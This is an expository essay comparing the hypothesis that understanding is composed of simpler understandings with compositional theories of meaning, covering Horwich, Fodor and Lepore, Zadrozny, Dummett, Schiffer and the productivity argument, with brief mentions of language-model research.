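# Can understanding be built from simpler understandings? A comparison with compositional theories of meaning

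## What it means for understanding to be built from parts

Composition of understanding is the hypothesis that understanding something complex consists of, or comes from, understanding simpler things and how they combine. Versions of it appear in philosophy, psychology, education and research on artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples. A related and better-known idea is compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole expression. Most modern research on linguistic meaning adopts this principle as a working assumption. The two ideas are easily confused, but the hypothesis needs its own support because it is about people, or anything else that understands, rather than words and sentences.

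The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004) gives the example "The rug is under the chair". "Rug" and "chair" each contribute a kind of object, and "the" narrows each kind to one particular thing that speaker and hearer can pick out. "Is under" contributes a relation with two places, a lower and an upper. English grammar assigns the lower place to the phrase before "is" and the upper place to the phrase after "under". If the nouns are swapped, the result is "The chair is under the rug", which describes a different scene even though each word keeps its meaning.

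Anyone who understands one of these sentences can understand the other. Philosophers use the term systematicity for this pattern, in which people who understand some expressions also understand others that rearrange the same parts. It usually comes with productivity, the ability to understand expressions one has never met before, which the logician Gottlob Frege traced to the fact that sentences have parts. The meanings of the two rug sentences are facts about English, and it takes a further step to reach a conclusion about its speakers, such as that the same people understand both.

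### The principle as an equation

The standard formal version goes back to the logician Richard Montague in 1970. In the current revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry it comes to this:

$$m(F(e_1, e_2, \dots, e_k)) = G(m(e_1), m(e_2), \dots, m(e_k))$$

Here $e_1$ to $e_k$ are expressions, and $F$ is a grammar rule that combines them into a larger expression. The function $m$ takes an expression to its meaning, and $G$ is an operation on meanings that corresponds to $F$. The equation requires that building the larger expression and then taking its meaning gives the same result as taking the meanings of the parts and combining them with $G$.

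Arithmetic is a convenient small language to try this on. Its simple expressions are the numerals "2", "3" and "4", and their meanings are numbers. One rule, $F_+$, takes two expressions, writes a plus sign between them and puts brackets around the result. Another, $F_\times$, does the same with a multiplication sign. The matching operations on meanings, $G_+$ and $G_\times$, are ordinary adding and multiplying. To find the meaning of "((2 + 3) × 4)", start from the inside:

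$$m(\text{"(2 + 3)"}) = G_+(m(\text{"2"}),\, m(\text{"3"})) = 2 + 3 = 5$$

$$m(\text{"((2 + 3) × 4)"}) = G_\times(m(\text{"(2 + 3)"}),\, m(\text{"4"})) = 5 \times 4 = 20$$

Combining the same numerals and signs in another order, as "(2 + (3 × 4))", gives 2 + 12 = 14. As with the rug and the chair, the difference comes from how the parts are combined. Janssen points out in *Compositionality* that what counts as a part depends on the grammar; "Mary does not cry" may have two parts or three, depending on the rules one adopts.

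In the second step, the multiplication receives the number 5 and no record of where it came from, so "(1 + 4)" would have given the same result. This is local compositionality. A weaker, global version lets the meaning of the whole depend on the entire history of its construction, including the parts of the parts. This difference matters when testing a machine. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) argues that the principle does not specify how the combining function works, so a language model that draws on distant context when it combines two words may still be compositional. If so, a test for strictly local combination checks for only one way of implementing compositionality.

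The equation is also weaker than it looks, since it requires only that some function $G$ exist. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* gives the example of a language in which the French sentence "Le chien aboie" means that the dog barks, "Le chat aboie" means that the cat dances, and "Le chat pue" means that the skunk eats. This language satisfies the equation because no two sentences with the same structure and synonymous parts have different meanings. The function can simply be a list of sentences and their meanings, though nobody could use that list to work out the meaning of a fourth sentence. A stronger condition is that a finite, rule-governed procedure lead from the parts to the whole. A still stronger one is that the meaning of "chien" be literally a piece of the meaning of "Le chien aboie". Even these conditions are about meanings, and such a procedure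 could exist without anybody using it.

The arithmetic example hides a further gap. The equation doesn't restrict what $m$ assigns, and in that example $m$ assigned numbers. Yet a person can understand "387 × 46" without knowing that it equals 17,802. So if the meaning of the expression is its value, understanding the expression is not the same as knowing its meaning.

The principle and the hypothesis can each hold without the other. Chess players write "Nb5" for a knight's move to the square b5. The symbols don't specify which knight moved or from where, but a reader who has followed the game from the opening position knows both. Players can follow the records of games they have never seen, so their understanding is productive, but they need more than the symbols and their order to work out the move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that one can rescue the principle by letting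 "N" pick out a particular knight in context, or by holding that the line means only that some knight went to b5. Either repair changes the theory of the notation but not what the players do.

The phrase "better late than never", an example from the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, illustrates the opposite case. A linguist can derive its meaning from its four words, but speakers may simply remember it.

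### Kinds of understanding

So far "understanding" has meant grasping what a sentence means. Philosophers who study knowledge mostly use the word for something else, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* sets the linguistic kind aside at the start. One kind it discusses is understanding why something is so. If faulty wiring burned down someone's house and they blame an arsonist, they don't understand why it burned down, even if they understand every sentence of the fire report. Being right about the cause may not be enough either. In an example from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a person learns from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides. Pritchard thinks she now knows why the tides rise and fall, but will keep asking questions until she grasps how the moon's gravity produces them.

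Another kind of understanding is the grasp of a subject matter, a body of information such as a theory or a period of history. Jonathan Kvanvig's examples are the presidency and politics. Stephen Grimm compares the thing understood to a system whose parts depend on one another. A student can memorise many facts from a textbook and still understand very little. For Kvanvig, this kind of understanding is distinctive because of how a person "combines pieces of information into a unified body" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding*, 2021).

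Understanding a subject by grasping its parts and how they combine sounds like composition almost by definition. But while a sentence has a grammar that more or less settles what its parts are and how they go together, we have no such grammar for a subject like the U.S. Civil War. If "how the parts combine" covers every connection a good historian grasps, the hypothesis that understanding is built from parts is close to trivial for subject matters. If it covers nothing beyond the separate facts, a student who has memorised the textbook without understanding the war is a counterexample. Any interesting version of the hypothesis has to specify which connections count.

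People are also poor judges of whether they have made the connections. The psychologist Frank Keil found that we often think we understand how pedalling drives a bicycle forward when our explanation is badly wrong. Presumably most of these people know what pedals, chains and wheels are, so their sense of understanding is weak evidence that they have put the parts together.

### Four versions of the hypothesis

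The phrase "built from" covers at least four different claims, and evidence for one of them may have no bearing on the others.

On the *constitution* version, understanding the whole is nothing more than understanding the parts and their combination. Whoever understands "the", "rug", "chair" and "is under", and how English puts them together, already understands "The rug is under the chair", much as whoever owns the left shoe and the right shoe owns the pair. The philosopher Paul Horwich made this view into a definition of understanding a sentence. It resembles what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on compositionality calls the building principle, on which the meaning of a sentence is itself a complex thing whose structure mirrors the sentence's. That principle is stronger than compositionality, but it concerns meanings, and even if a sentence's meaning is built from the meanings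 of its parts, understanding the sentence may not consist of understanding those parts.

The natural way to test constitution is to look for counterexamples. One would be a person who understands all the parts and the grammar but not the whole. The other would be a person who understands the whole but not one of its parts, like a traveller who understands "s'il vous plaît" as "please" but doesn't know what "plaît" means. Experiments can supply such cases, but whether they count as counterexamples is partly a matter for argument. A defender can attribute the first kind of failure to tiredness or a sentence too long to hold in mind, and can reply that the phrase is one long word for the traveller.

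In the *processing* version, the understander, whether a person or a machine, works out the whole from the parts each time. A reader surely does this, at least roughly, with a sentence like "There is a cauliflower-shaped spacecraft from Saturn on television", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry offers as one nobody has taught us. It is much less clear that readers do this with stock phrases. The philosopher Ryan Nefdt, whose scheme the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adopts, distinguishes three kinds of compositionality. In process compositionality, people actually carry out the combining. In state compositionality, the expression merely has a compositional analysis, and in outcome compositionality, behaviour looks compositional whatever produced it. The processing version is a claim of process compositionality. An older revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy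 entry warned that if the rules pairing grammar with meaning must have some psychological reality, the claim becomes "completely different" from the principle of compositionality.

Baggio, van Lambalgen and Hagoort show why the difference matters in *The Processing Consequences of Compositionality*. "Flat" means different things in "flat tyre", "flat beer" and "flat note". A theorist can preserve the principle of compositionality by listing a separate meaning of "flat" for each kind of noun, but the extra meanings take up memory, and part of the principle's appeal was that it saved memory. The three argue that a mechanism that derived all of these meanings from one basic meaning would be better, though it might combine words in a less simple way.

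They also suggest a test. "Resemble" normally describes an unchanging state, so "She is resembling her mother" sounds wrong, yet "She is resembling her mother more and more every day" is fine. The reader might retrieve a second, dynamic meaning of "resemble" from memory, or might start with the ordinary meaning and recompute it on reaching "more and more every day". These operations might leave different traces in brain activity. Correct answers alone would not separate them, because the reader understands the sentence either way. The useful evidence for the processing version is therefore timing, brain recordings and, for machines, direct inspection of their internal workings. Beckmann and Queloz (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* that findings from such inspection undermine the picture of language models as mere imitators, but only once they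 form part of a theoretical account of what understanding is.

According to the *learning* version, the simpler understanding must come first in time, as when a pupil has to grasp adding before multiplying. *On modelling the emergence of logical thinking* (2019) describes explaining as breaking an unknown concept into more elementary ones that the learner already has, and understanding as connecting the new concept to them. The paper also notes that this decomposition has to stop somewhere, since no amount of words could make anybody understand the colour red.

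Language is an awkward case for the learning version. Children do not learn words one by one before starting on sentences. Someone may learn "four" from hearing "Jupiter has four moons" and later use it to work out new sentences. The processing version then holds for them, while the learning version seems to fail. The reverse happens when someone once worked out "better late than never" word by word and now recalls it whole. Observing that people usually learn simple things first is not enough to test the learning version, because schools teach those things first. Researchers need to teach the simpler material to one group, withhold it from another, and see whether the second group still gains the complex understanding.

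In the *make-up* version, the thing that understands consists of simpler things that understand less, whatever the structure of what it understands. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik (2024), in *A theory of understanding for artificial intelligence*, describe a driver, Bob, who is bad at explaining or identifying safe driving but has an excellent record in a car whose safety system prompts him. The system may contain many rules of safe driving, but it cannot drive without Bob. One might then treat Bob and the system together as a single subject that understands safe driving better than either does alone. Zhang, Aronowitz and Aspuru-Guzik are wary of treating only the pair as the subject, because this hides how Bob depends on the aid.

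Their own account allows for such a subject, since it does not require the subject to be one person, or a person at all. They characterise a subject's understanding of something by the full set of outputs it produces from relevant inputs, where a judge, whom they call the verifier, decides which inputs are relevant. (They call any such turning of inputs into an output "composition", a much broader use of the word than the one here.) For example, a verifier might ask somebody what makes the sky blue, and also ask to be shown the blue sky of the moon, to find out whether the person realises that this is impossible.

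To test the make-up version, we can watch Bob drive with the safety system off, run the system on a road without a driver, and compare both with Bob and the system together. This can show that the pair does what neither component can do alone. Whether the components understand a little or nothing, and whether the pair understands anything or only drives well, depends on what one takes understanding to be. Someone who thinks it requires a conscious grasp of why a manoeuvre is safe will not credit the pair with any understanding that Bob lacks, even if the pair drives excellently.

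## Whether knowing the words and the grammar is already understanding the sentence

On the constitution version of the hypothesis, a speaker who knows the words "dogs" and "bark", and knows what English does with a plural noun followed by a verb, already understands "Dogs bark". Paul Horwich holds an unusually strong form of this view. In *The Composition of Meanings* (1997), he defined understanding a complex expression of one's own language, idioms aside, as "nothing over and above" understanding its parts and knowing how the grammar joins them. On his view, once people know what the words mean and have worked out how they fit together, no further process is needed for them to understand the sentence.

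The definition goes with an account of meaning that Horwich restates in *A fresh look at compositionality*. "Mars rotates" results from applying a word that means ROTATES to a word that means MARS, and so does the Italian "Marte gira". Horwich calls this the sentence's construction property, and he thinks that having that property simply is having that meaning. Compositionality is then easy to explain, because if a sentence means what it does just by having words with those meanings in that arrangement, the word meanings and the arrangement fix what it means.

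Horwich also concludes that compositionality doesn't limit what word meanings can be. Perhaps "Mars" has its meaning because of how people use the word, which is his own view, or because they associate a stereotype with it, or because they can recognise the planet. In each case, "Mars rotates" gets its meaning from its construction. He is arguing against the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that we can make sense of compositionality only by treating the meaning of a sentence as its truth condition, the way the world has to be for the sentence to be true.

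### The bank balance

In *Why Compositionality Won't Go Away*, the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore say they think Horwich has confused the question of what fixes a sentence's meaning with the question of what makes it true that somebody understands it. A sentence's words and grammar may completely determine its meaning without determining whether anyone understands it.

They compare this with a bank account. Jones started with three dollars, deposited two and withdrew one. Those facts determine that the balance is four dollars, and no other fact bears on it. But Jones may know all of them and not know the balance, because he hasn't done the sum. The following pattern of argument is therefore invalid:

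- That P determines that Q.
- Jones knows that P.
- Therefore Jones knows that Q.

Fodor and Lepore apply the same pattern to language. The meanings of "John", "loves" and "Mary", together with the grammar, determine that "John loves Mary" means that John loves Mary. But even if Bill knows the meanings and the grammar, it doesn't follow that he knows what the sentence means.

Horwich accepts that Jones may have some figuring out to do, but denies that Bill does. Jones's belief about his balance is explicit, a mental state that itself affects what he says and does. Knowledge of one's own language is implicit. For Horwich, Bill's implicit knowledge that "John runs" means that John runs consists only in the sentence's having that meaning for him, which in turn consists in what "John" and "runs" mean to him and how he takes them to combine. On this view, Bill cannot understand the words and how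 they combine yet lack knowledge of what the sentence means.

Much depends on whether Horwich is entitled to this. Fodor and Lepore see no reason why implicit beliefs should differ from explicit ones in this way. Both might be brain states, and people might reach both by inference, though unconsciously in the case of implicit beliefs. They suspect that Horwich has confused the contrast between implicit and explicit knowledge with a different one, which a puzzle sentence illustrates.

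### Dogs that dogs dog

Their puzzle sentence is "Dogs dogs dogs dog dog dogs". They explain all its words and grammar and remark that a reader might know all this and still not understand it. But the sentence as printed appears to lack a verb. This is easier to see with different words in the same positions, as in "Mice cats dogs chase eat cheese". The dogs chase the cats and the mice eat the cheese, but there is no verb for what the cats do to the mice. Adding a verb would fix the sentence, but it is simpler to drop a noun and use "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs", which has the same grammar as "Mice cats chase eat cheese".

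All the reader needs is a noun, a verb and two rules:

1. The noun "dogs" means dogs, and the verb "to dog" means to follow someone persistently.
2. English speakers can leave out "that" in a phrase like "mice that cats chase". So "dogs dogs dog" can mean dogs that dogs follow.
3. A verb and its object make a predicate, so the remaining words, "dog dogs", mean follow dogs.
4. The sentence therefore means that dogs that dogs follow, follow dogs. In other words, the dogs with a dog on their tail are themselves on the tail of some dogs.

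Most fluent readers of English already knew the noun, the verb and both rules, yet the sentence probably still looked like gibberish at first. If understanding a sentence were only knowing its parts and how they are combined, these readers should have had nothing left to do after step 3. The missing verb in the printed version somewhat helps Fodor and Lepore's case, since a reader who knows every word and rule can easily miss the omission.

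Horwich answers that psychological limits, not compositionality, explain why we fail to understand long or complex expressions. Fodor and Lepore compare this to what they call the Silly Argument, which says that the weight of a rock doesn't explain why you can't lift it, because your muscles do. Both the weight and the muscles matter. Likewise, we struggle with the sentence about the dogs because our minds have trouble getting from its words and structure to its meaning, which presupposes that grasping the words and structure is not already understanding the sentence.

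### Being equipped to understand and actually understanding

Fodor and Lepore contrast dispositional with occurrent understanding. Dispositional understanding is being equipped to understand a sentence. Linguists mean this when they say that an English speaker understands infinitely many sentences, including ones that nobody will ever utter. Occurrent understanding is an event that happens at a particular time, just as the thought that the cat is stuck in the closet might occur to John at 3:17.

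They concede to Horwich that implicit and merely dispositional understanding may well amount to no more than grasping the grammar and the meanings of the words. A person can infer only what at some point occurs to them, consciously or not, so nobody infers a merely dispositional belief. But they do not extend the concession to occurrent understanding. A reader of "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" understands it dispositionally from the start, but occurrently only after some work.

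This seems right, and it means the constitution version has to be judged separately for dispositional and occurrent understanding. The version is plausible for dispositional understanding, though close to true by stipulation, because being equipped to understand a sentence, setting aside limits of memory, attention and time, is more or less just knowing its words and grammar. By that standard, an English speaker understands a sentence with three hundred nested clauses that no human being could follow. The version fails for occurrent understanding, because someone can know the words and grammar and still not grasp the sentence when reading it.

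The bank balance example shows only that the definition allows for an inference when people understand a sentence, not that they perform one every time. Understanding "Dogs bark" doesn't feel like doing a sum, but if the inference is unconscious, we wouldn't expect it to feel like anything.

The philosopher and linguist Paul Pietroski objects to settling this question by definition. In *The Undeflated Domain of Semantics* he points to things that native speakers know when they understand a sentence. They know that if "John ran slowly" is true, so is "John ran". They can hear "You cannot stop a philosopher with a theory" as being about a philosopher who has a theory or about using a theory to stop a philosopher. They know that "Was the child who lost kept crying" can't be used to ask whether the lost child kept crying. One may define a thinner notion of understanding that leaves these abilities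 out, but whether anyone understands sentences in that way is then a hypothesis to test.

Horwich could reply that all of this follows from the meanings of the words and their arrangement. But he specifies the meaning of "slowly" only as SLOWLY, which doesn't explain why "John ran slowly" implies "John ran". Pietroski mentions an explanation that many linguists accept. "John ran slowly" reports that there was an event which John carried out, which was a running, and which was slow. If all three conditions hold, the first two hold, so John ran. Pietroski allows that this explanation may be wrong, but it is at least an account of what the speaker grasps in grasping how the words combine.

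### A language in which to infer

Horwich also argues that inference cannot explain compositionality at the fundamental level, even if it sometimes happens. Inferences take place in some language, if only a mental one, and the complex expressions of that language need meanings too. If they got their meanings by inference, that inference would need a still more basic language, and so on without end.

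Fodor and Lepore answer with the language of thought, the hypothesis that people think in mental symbols that have their own grammar and meanings. On this view, people have to translate an English sentence into this mental language, which they call Mentalese, before they can use the information in it. Mentalese itself needs no translation because people already think in it.

Fodor and Lepore give a reason for treating English and Mentalese differently. English hides the logical structure of its sentences. "Everyone loves someone" might mean that each person loves somebody, or that there is one person whom everybody loves. A hearer has to work out which structure is intended, because what follows from the sentence depends on it. Mentalese, as they conceive it, would have a different sentence for each reading and would display the structure openly, so the mind's operations could work on it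 directly. Understanding English would then take inference that thinking in Mentalese would not, although both languages are compositional. To stop the regress, Fodor and Lepore only need this story to be coherent and don't have to prove that anybody has such a language, though they also think the story is probably true.

The reply stops the regress, but anyone who gives it must accept a view of Mentalese very close to Horwich's view of English. On this view, a thinker has a complex thought in Mentalese just by having the right symbols occur in the right arrangement, with no further step. Fodor and Lepore themselves insist that inference and compositionality are independent. A finite language made up entirely of idioms would not be compositional, yet its users might still have to work out each idiom's hidden logical structure.

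### What the words have to be like

Fodor and Lepore accept Horwich's claim about word meaning as literally stated. If compositionality requires only that words and grammar fix the meaning of the sentence, it doesn't rule out any account of word meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an extreme example in which the meanings of simple words are tables and chairs, and the meaning of a sentence is a diagram of its grammar with the furniture attached at the ends of the branches.

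Fodor and Lepore want compositionality to help explain why people who can think that John snores and that flounders swim can also think that flounders snore. They argue that this explanation works only if a word makes the same contribution to every sentence, and that a stereotype's contribution varies. For example, the stereotype of a swimming flounder involves fins, unlike that of a swimming person. They conclude that word meanings can't be stereotypes.

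Horwich answers that Fodor and Lepore rely on a Uniformity Assumption, that whatever kind of thing gives a word its meaning must also give a sentence its meaning. A defender of stereotypes can deny this. "Swim" could keep the same stereotype in every phrase, while the picture of the flounder with its fins belongs to the whole phrase and, on Horwich's account, has nothing to do with what the phrase means. Fodor and Lepore have an independent argument for uniformity. They observe that people practically never understand "dogs bark" without understanding "dogs" and "bark", and they think the best explanation is that the meaning of the sentence literally contains the meanings of the words. This observation is about what people understand, so it is open to counterexamples like the traveller's "s'il vous plaît", unless the phrase counts as an idiom, which Fodor and Lepore exempt.

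### Proofs that any meanings will do

Some mathematical results seem to support Horwich's view that compositionality is easy to achieve. Wlodek Zadrozny claims in *From compositional to systematic semantics* that anyone can turn any assignment of meanings into a compositional one, so the standard definition is "formally vacuous". One of his examples, the ordinary numerals, illustrates both the problem and the trick he uses to make meanings compositional.

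A grammar can build "347" by adding a digit on the right, so that its parts are "34" and "7". The value of the whole is then ten times the value of "34", plus 7, and the same rule works for every numeral. If the grammar instead adds digits on the left, the parts are "3" and "47", and Zadrozny proves that no polynomial, meaning no fixed formula of additions and multiplications, gives the value of the whole from the values of the parts. Leading zeros illustrate the difficulty. "7" and "07" both stand for seven, but putting a 3 in front gives 37 in one case and 307 in the other. Because the parts have the same meanings and combine in the same way but the wholes differ, no function on the values could satisfy the equation for compositionality.

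The logician Dag Westerståhl describes an easy way to make any language compositional in *On Mathematical Proofs of the Vacuity of Compositionality* (1998). Every meaning is replaced by a pair consisting of the expression itself and its old meaning, so "7" now means ("7", seven) and "07" means ("07", seven). Since no two expressions share a meaning any longer, parts with the same meanings can never yield wholes with different meanings, and the equation holds automatically.

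Zadrozny's own construction is more elaborate. Write $s.t$ for the expression $s$ followed by the expression $t$, and let $m$ be any assignment of meanings. He proves that there is a new assignment $\mu$ for which

$$\mu(s.t) = \mu(s)(\mu(t)) \quad \text{and} \quad \mu(s)(s) = m(s)$$

In Zadrozny's construction, the new meaning of an expression is a function, which can be pictured as a lookup table. His example is "high seas", where "high" has nothing to do with height. The table for "high" has a row for "high" itself, which returns its old meaning, a row for "wall", which leads to a high wall, and a row for "seas", which leads to the open sea. By the first half of the formula, looking up $t$ in the table for $s$ gives the new meaning of the two together. By the second half, looking up $s$ in its own table gives the old meaning of $s$. Because an expression might combine with itself, some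 tables need a row for themselves, so Zadrozny uses a version of set theory in which a set can contain itself.

Theo Janssen proved a related theorem about the grammar. For any set of expressions that a computer could list, with any meanings at all, there is a grammar and a set of operations on meanings that match each other as compositionality requires. But the theorem allows the grammar to be invented, so Westerståhl objects that it is of no use to somebody who already has a grammar of English and wants to know whether English meanings follow it. Janssen himself warned against reading too much into the result.

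None of this shows whether the actual meanings of expressions combine according to the language's actual grammar, and it shows even less about understanding. The table for "high", like the list of French sentences and their meanings, doesn't help with an unfamiliar phrase, because whoever writes the table must already know what "high seas" means. Requiring that a computer be able to work out the new meanings doesn't help either, since Zadrozny shows that it can do so whenever it can work out the old ones.

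A better repair for the numerals is to let each one stand for both its value and its number of digits, so that "07" means seven in two digits. Putting a 3 in front of a numeral then means multiplying 3 by ten once for each digit in that numeral and adding the numeral's value. This also changes what the parts mean, but only by adding one fact that readers can see on the page, and a child could use the rule on numerals nobody has ever written. In a later paper, *Minimum Description Length and Compositionality*, Zadrozny proposes to define compositional semantics as the simplest semantics that obeys the principle, which would favour a short rule over a long table.

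One complaint about Zadrozny's theorem was that his tables treat synonyms as if they differed in meaning. In reply, Lappin and Zadrozny prove in *Compositionality, Synonymy, and the Systematic Representation of Meaning* that a version of the construction gives two expressions the same new meaning whenever speakers can swap them everywhere without changing the meaning of the whole. If swapping "eye doctor" for "ophthalmologist" can turn a true report of somebody's beliefs into a false one, then any compositional assignment has to give the two expressions different meanings. The mathematics is correct, but it does not answer Westerståhl's objection that nobody had given a reason for giving them different meanings apart from saving the principle of compositionality.

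### Knowing that and knowing how

Heck's *Is Compositionality a Trivial Principle?* uses the same kind of example against Horwich. It describes a theory whose basic items are the twenty-six letters and the space. In this theory, "a" means whatever "a" means, and so on, and a string of letters means whatever results from combining their meanings in that order. One can then derive that "dogs bark" means that dogs bark, just as Horwich derives it from the words. The letter theory plainly doesn't explain why the sentence means what it does. Heck concludes that Horwich's derivation doesn't either, because it has the same form.

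The natural response is that letters are the wrong parts. Heck agrees, but asks what entitles Horwich to say so. Linguists choose among possible structures for a sentence partly by asking which one lets them explain its meaning from its parts, and Horwich has given up that kind of explanation. He keeps only the claim that some function leads from the parts to the whole. Heck thinks this says only that the parts determine the meaning, when the interesting question is how they do.

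Unlike Horwich's theory, a theory that says how the meanings of words combine can be wrong about adverbs. Suppose the meaning of a verb phrase is the set of people it is true of. Then "passionately" would have to take us from the set of people who ate broccoli to the set of people who ate it passionately. If the same people ate broccoli and cauliflower, the two starting sets are identical, so anyone who ate broccoli passionately must have eaten cauliflower passionately too. But someone could eat both and eat only the broccoli passionately, so this theory is wrong.

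Heck adds that this doesn't make Horwich's claim about what constitutes sentence meaning false. Horwich denies that his account leaves compositionality with no explanatory role. If laws of use govern each word, he thinks we can explain the use of a whole sentence from those laws and the arrangement of the words, much as the behaviour of a physical system follows from the laws governing its components and their arrangement. For "red" the law might be, very roughly, that people accept "That's red" when red things are present. This partly answers Heck, but only as far as Horwich can supply the laws, including one for the effect of combining a subject with a predicate.

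The hypothesis about understanding likewise has almost no content, for sentences or for subject matters, until someone specifies which parts count and what a person grasps in grasping their combination. If the parts are letters, it is plainly false, because someone can know the alphabet and spell "dogs bark" without knowing what it means.

### Understanding as the ability to recognise a proof

Fodor and Lepore's reply depends on separating the theory of meaning from the theory of understanding. The philosopher Michael Dummett rejected that separation. He held that a theory of meaning fails to serve the purpose philosophers want it for if it doesn't immediately yield a theory of understanding. In *A Plea for Understanding*, Longworth (2009) describes the questions the two theories answer as what the facts about a language are and how speakers can use them, and interprets Dummett as demanding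 that the answers fit together.

Dummett argued that if understanding a sentence is a kind of knowledge, a speaker must be able to show that they have it. If the meaning of "An odd number of raindrops fell on London on 1 May 1600" is its truth condition, a speaker who understands it knows what would make it true. But the speaker cannot find out whether it is true and so, Dummett thought, cannot fully display that knowledge. He preferred to say that understanding a sentence is knowing what would count as a proof of it, because a speaker can always show this knowledge by judging whether a proposed proof really is a proof.

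In *Understanding, proofs, and compositionality*, Peter Pagin argues that this account is at odds with compositionality. If meanings are compositional, speakers can work out what counts as a proof of a sentence by combining what they know about its parts. But this knowledge isn't guaranteed to let them recognise every proof of the sentence. For example, on the usual account of "if", a proof of "if A then B" is a method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A student may know this, and know a proof of A or of B on sight, and still be unable to tell whether a particular method works for every proof of A. By Dummett's standard the student doesn't understand the sentence, despite having all the knowledge that its parts and their combination provide.

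We have to give up either the standard or the claim that meaning is compositional. Most people would probably give up the standard, since it seems harsh to say that the student doesn't understand the sentence. *Compositionality and the Manifestation Challenge* traces Dummett's case against truth conditions to the same source, the idea that understanding a sentence often includes an ability to recognise whether its truth condition holds. The more we require for understanding, the less likely it is that understanding the parts will be enough for understanding the whole.

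### Understanding without a compositional semantics

Stephen Schiffer, in *Expression-Meaning and Vagueness*, questions whether speakers need a compositional language. He argues against the claim that speakers can know what new sentences say only if their language has a theory that derives each sentence's truth conditions from its parts. He argues that no spoken language has such a theory, since nearly every word is vague.

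Suppose Jack calls someone a boy. If the word contributes a precise property to his sentence, it might be that of being a human male no more than 530,156,794 seconds old, which is a little under seventeen years. But the limit could equally be 530,156,795 seconds, and nothing about Jack or the English language determines which. The blurry boundary also shifts from one use of the word to the next. Schiffer therefore concludes that it is false to say that "boy" is true of someone if and only if he is a boy, because the last "boy" in that statement has its own boundary, which other uses of the word needn't share. Most theorists consider ignoring vagueness a harmless simplification, as Schiffer admits he once did, and won't accept his conclusion.

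His positive proposal is easier to separate from the argument about vagueness. Like Fodor and Lepore, he supposes that people think in a mental language. Each mental sentence has a conceptual role, its pattern of causal connections with perception, action and other mental sentences. When someone comes to believe the mental counterpart of "Morgan is a nine-year-old human male", they also come to believe "Morgan is a boy" and "It's true that Morgan is a boy". If they also believe that Jane uttered "Morgan is a boy", they come to believe that what Jane said is true. They have evaluated a sentence that may be new to them without using any theory of truth conditions. On this view, understanding one's own language consists only in its words having counterparts in one's mental language. Understanding a foreign language involves pairing its expressions with one's own by similarity of role.

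Schiffer calls this a rough sketch, and it does little to explain the facts Pietroski asks about, such as why "John ran slowly" guarantees "John ran". In reply to Schiffer's earlier work, Pietroski complained that a mapping from English into a mental language explains nothing until someone spells it out.

Schiffer still builds complex understanding from simpler understanding. In his sketch, the conceptual role of a complex mental expression depends on the roles of its parts. But he abandons the idea that the parts have contents that combine to give a truth condition. If he is right, people could understand sentences through their parts even in a language for which no compositional theory of truth conditions is correct.

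## What the ability to understand new sentences shows

Hardly anybody has ever met the sentence "The dentist's parrot has resigned from the orchestra", yet any speaker of English understands it at once. Frege thought we can do this only because we can construct the sense of a sentence out of parts that correspond to its words. His remark, from about 1914, contains the most common argument for compositionality, the argument from productivity. In the version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy it runs roughly as follows:

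1. Competent speakers understand complex expressions they have never encountered.
2. So they must already know something from which they can work out, without further information, what such an expression means.
3. The only plausible candidate is their knowledge of the parts' meanings and of how the parts combine.
4. So the meanings of the parts and the way they combine determine the meaning of the whole.

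This is an inference to the best explanation. We accept the conclusion because nothing else seems to explain what speakers can do, so any plausible rival explanation weakens the inference.

The argument relies on a claim about understanding, though its conclusion is about meanings. If that claim is right, people work out what at least some sentences mean from their parts, which supports a modest form of the processing version of the hypothesis. The claim also fits the constitution version for dispositional understanding, since speakers seem to need only words and grammar to be able to understand a new sentence. It has no bearing on the make-up version. It also has no bearing on the learning version, because speakers may have learned the words from earlier sentences.

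The philosopher Zoltán Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, distinguishes the principle of compositionality from what he calls the psychologist's principle, that we understand a complex expression by understanding its structure and its constituents. He argues that our ability to understand new sentences gives us reason to think that we sometimes do this, but not that we always do.

Some philosophers and linguists start from the stronger premise that speakers can understand infinitely many sentences. The psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland doubted this, citing "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", which is very hard to follow although it has only nine words. Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn replied that other sentences with clauses inside clauses are easy, like those in the nursery rhyme about the house that Jack built. The argument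 doesn't need the stronger premise, though, because even one new sentence raises the question of how speakers understand it.

### Exceptions and other explanations

Idioms are the obvious exceptions. Nobody could work out from "kick" and "bucket" that a man who kicked the bucket has died, and the linguist Ray Jackendoff estimated that English has about twenty-five thousand idioms. Defenders of compositionality often count an idiom as one long word. This begs the question unless something other than its meaning marks it as an idiom. Del Pinal offers a partial answer in *The Structure of Semantic Competence*. "By and large" hardly ever changes its form, so it behaves like a word. But people say that a suspect "quickly spilled some of the beans", which suggests that "spill" and "beans" here mean "reveal" and "secrets" and combine in the normal way. This doesn't seem to help with "kick the bucket",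 since no part of dying corresponds to the bucket.

Speakers have to learn idioms one at a time, so a language can have only finitely many of them. The argument can allow for idioms by concluding only that language is mostly compositional. Szabó also worries that the expressions we hear may be a biased sample. If hearers couldn't work out the meanings of some expressions in the usual way, speakers would presumably avoid them, and we would rarely hear the counterexamples.

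Even for ordinary sentences, the argument may show less than it seems to. Pagin and Westerståhl point out in *Compositionality II* that speakers need only some procedure for working out the meaning of a new sentence, and that procedure need not be compositional. For example, anybody can work out what "307" stands for, even if the grammar builds numerals by adding digits on the left, so that the values of the parts don't determine the value of the whole.

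Szabó makes a similar point about spoken numerals. In "five hundred eighty two", English grammar presumably groups "eighty two" together. But the easiest way to work out the number is from left to right, by starting with five, multiplying by ten and adding eight to get fifty-eight, then multiplying by ten and adding two. A hearer who does this builds an understanding of the whole from simpler pieces, but one of those pieces, fifty-eight, doesn't correspond to any grammatical part of the expression. So the composition of understanding could hold here even though the argument fails to support the principle of compositionality.

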